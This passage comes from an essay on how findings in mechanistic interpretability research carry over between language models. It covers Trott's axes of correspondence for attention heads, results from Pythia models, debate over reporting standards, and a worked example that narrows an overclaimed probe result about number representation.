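A claim can also generalise from one model to others, but then we must decide what counts as the same finding. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds two attention heads that track noun phrases, heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small Pythia model. If someone retrained the model with a new random seed, we would have no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to track noun phrases again, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. A broader claim might still generalise, and Trott suggests five respects in which it could.

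| Axis of correspondence | What two models would share |
|---|---|
| Functional | heads that do the same job |
| Developmental | heads that appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | heads in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | heads with similar connections to other components |
| Configurational | heads whose weights have a similar geometry |

To claim that two circuits do the same thing, we only need to show that they match on the functional axis. Comparing them on the other axes as well is more informative, and a mechanism can match on some axes but not others.

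*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* tests two of the axes on attention heads that attend to the previous token. Trott chose these heads because they are simple and probably useful to any language model. The study covered Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size. At 16 points in training, Trott measured how much each head attended to the previous token in a set of English stories.

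The heads appeared at about the same time in all the models, after roughly 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens. A curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in each model's strongest head. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more sharply. The heads' location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others.

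The correlation between two models' training curves averaged 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for different sizes. These figures probably overstate the agreement, because any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly. The common starting point is more informative. The study also measured only where the heads attend, so it doesn't show that they do the same job in each model, which is the one thing a claim of identity must establish. All the models also had the same training data and a similar design.

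Still, the axes help researchers state what they expect to carry over. "Direction 512 in layer 12 represents quantity" can't generalise to another model, because its coordinates have no fixed meaning there. Other researchers could test a claim that could generalise, such as "Models of this type develop a direction in their middle layers that tracks quantity and affects their answers."

### Strict requirements and narrower claims

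One objection to these standards is their cost. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their full framework could be too expensive for large studies, and Lan and colleagues expect exhaustive tests to be impossible on the largest models. If every paper had to find its mechanism in a second family of models, only well-funded groups could publish.

Strict rules could also discourage exploratory work. Lan and colleagues themselves think it was good for a young field to start without firm standards, when nobody yet knew which practices worked. They want minimal guidelines that researchers can debate and revise on a shared platform that also stores replications and negative results. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would flag the claims that depended on it. A completed checklist can also make weak evidence look rigorous, and Lin and Liu recognise the risk that authors will fill in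 a required section with boilerplate.

Some findings are useful even if they do not generalise. A company that wants to know why its own model refuses harmless requests may not care whether other models work the same way. Trott accepts that generalisation between models would not matter if interpretability were the study of individual cases. But he argues that the field mostly seeks more general findings, and that lessons which transfer between models would save researchers from starting again with each new one.

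Most of these objections are much weaker if researchers can narrow the claim instead of running more tests. Under Lin and Liu's proposal, authors who don't want to defend a causal claim can describe what they observed. *External Validity* suggests wording such as "Robust in GPT-2; cross-family transfer not tested". This adds only a sentence to the paper, and exploratory and local findings remain publishable.

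A narrow claim still needs some controls. "This probe reads quantity on our 200 prompts" is misleading if a probe on an untrained network does equally well. Even the most exploratory study should include baselines like this, because they test whether there is a finding at all. Tests on other prompts, ranges and models can wait until someone wants to make a broader claim.

### A hypothetical claim, rewritten

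In this invented example, a paper states, "This direction encodes quantity and is a primitive, because it works at twice the training range." The researcher gave a pretrained language model addition problems and fitted a linear probe to predict the first number, using first numbers from 0 to 99. When the first number ranged from 0 to 198, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the true numbers. The researcher ran no interventions and tested no other models.

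The training range here is the probe's, not the language model's, so the test says nothing about how the model handles unfamiliar sizes.

The word "works" is also too vague. If the reading stopped growing at 99, its correlation with numbers from 0 to 198 would still be about 0.89, and if it reflected only the number of digits, about 0.87. The observed 0.98 counts against both, but a reading proportional to the square root of the number would also reach 0.98. The researcher could distinguish this from a linear reading by comparing the rise from 0 to 49 with the rise from 49 to 196. A linear reading rises three times as much over the second range, while a square-root reading rises equally over both.

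| Words in the claim | Missing control | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "works" | a measure of error, chosen before the test | readings that drift away from the true number above 99 |
| "this direction" | a probe fitted to shuffled numbers, and one on an untrained model | either does about as well |
| "encodes" | copying the reading from one problem into another, with random directions for comparison | the answer doesn't change, or random directions change it as much |
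| "quantity" | number words, counted objects, and digits that aren't quantities, such as phone numbers | the direction ignores "twelve" or responds equally to phone numbers |
| "a primitive" | changing tens and units separately; other seeds and methods; other models | the direction splits into parts, or other methods find a different but equally good set |

If the probe had failed on numbers above 99, the researcher would also have needed to test it on numbers held out from the middle of its training range, to tell whether it failed because the numbers were large or because they were unfamiliar.

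The proposals would catch different faults in this claim. Bugaud's proposal would require the researcher to fix the measure of success in advance, and *External Validity* would reject the claim because no intervention supports it. The approach of Lee and colleagues would lead the researcher to test the claim on the phone numbers, because "quantity" and "any string of digits" agree on every addition problem. Palumbo and colleagues would ask what the model does with the reading afterwards, which the claim leaves out. Lin and Liu would ask the researcher to state the assumption behind "primitive", which is that the model's features have one correct basis and that this direction belongs to it.

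The evidence supports a narrower statement:

> On addition problems in this model, the readings of a linear probe fitted to first numbers from 0 to 99 correlate at 0.98 with first numbers from 0 to 198. We have not tested whether the model uses the probe's direction.

If copying the reading between problems changed the answers as predicted, and doing the same with random directions did not, the researcher could replace the second sentence with "The model uses this direction when adding first numbers up to 198." The researcher could use the word "quantity" only if the tests on number words and counted objects supported it. They would have to replace "primitive" with a more specific claim they had tested, for example that attempts to change the tens and units separately had failed.
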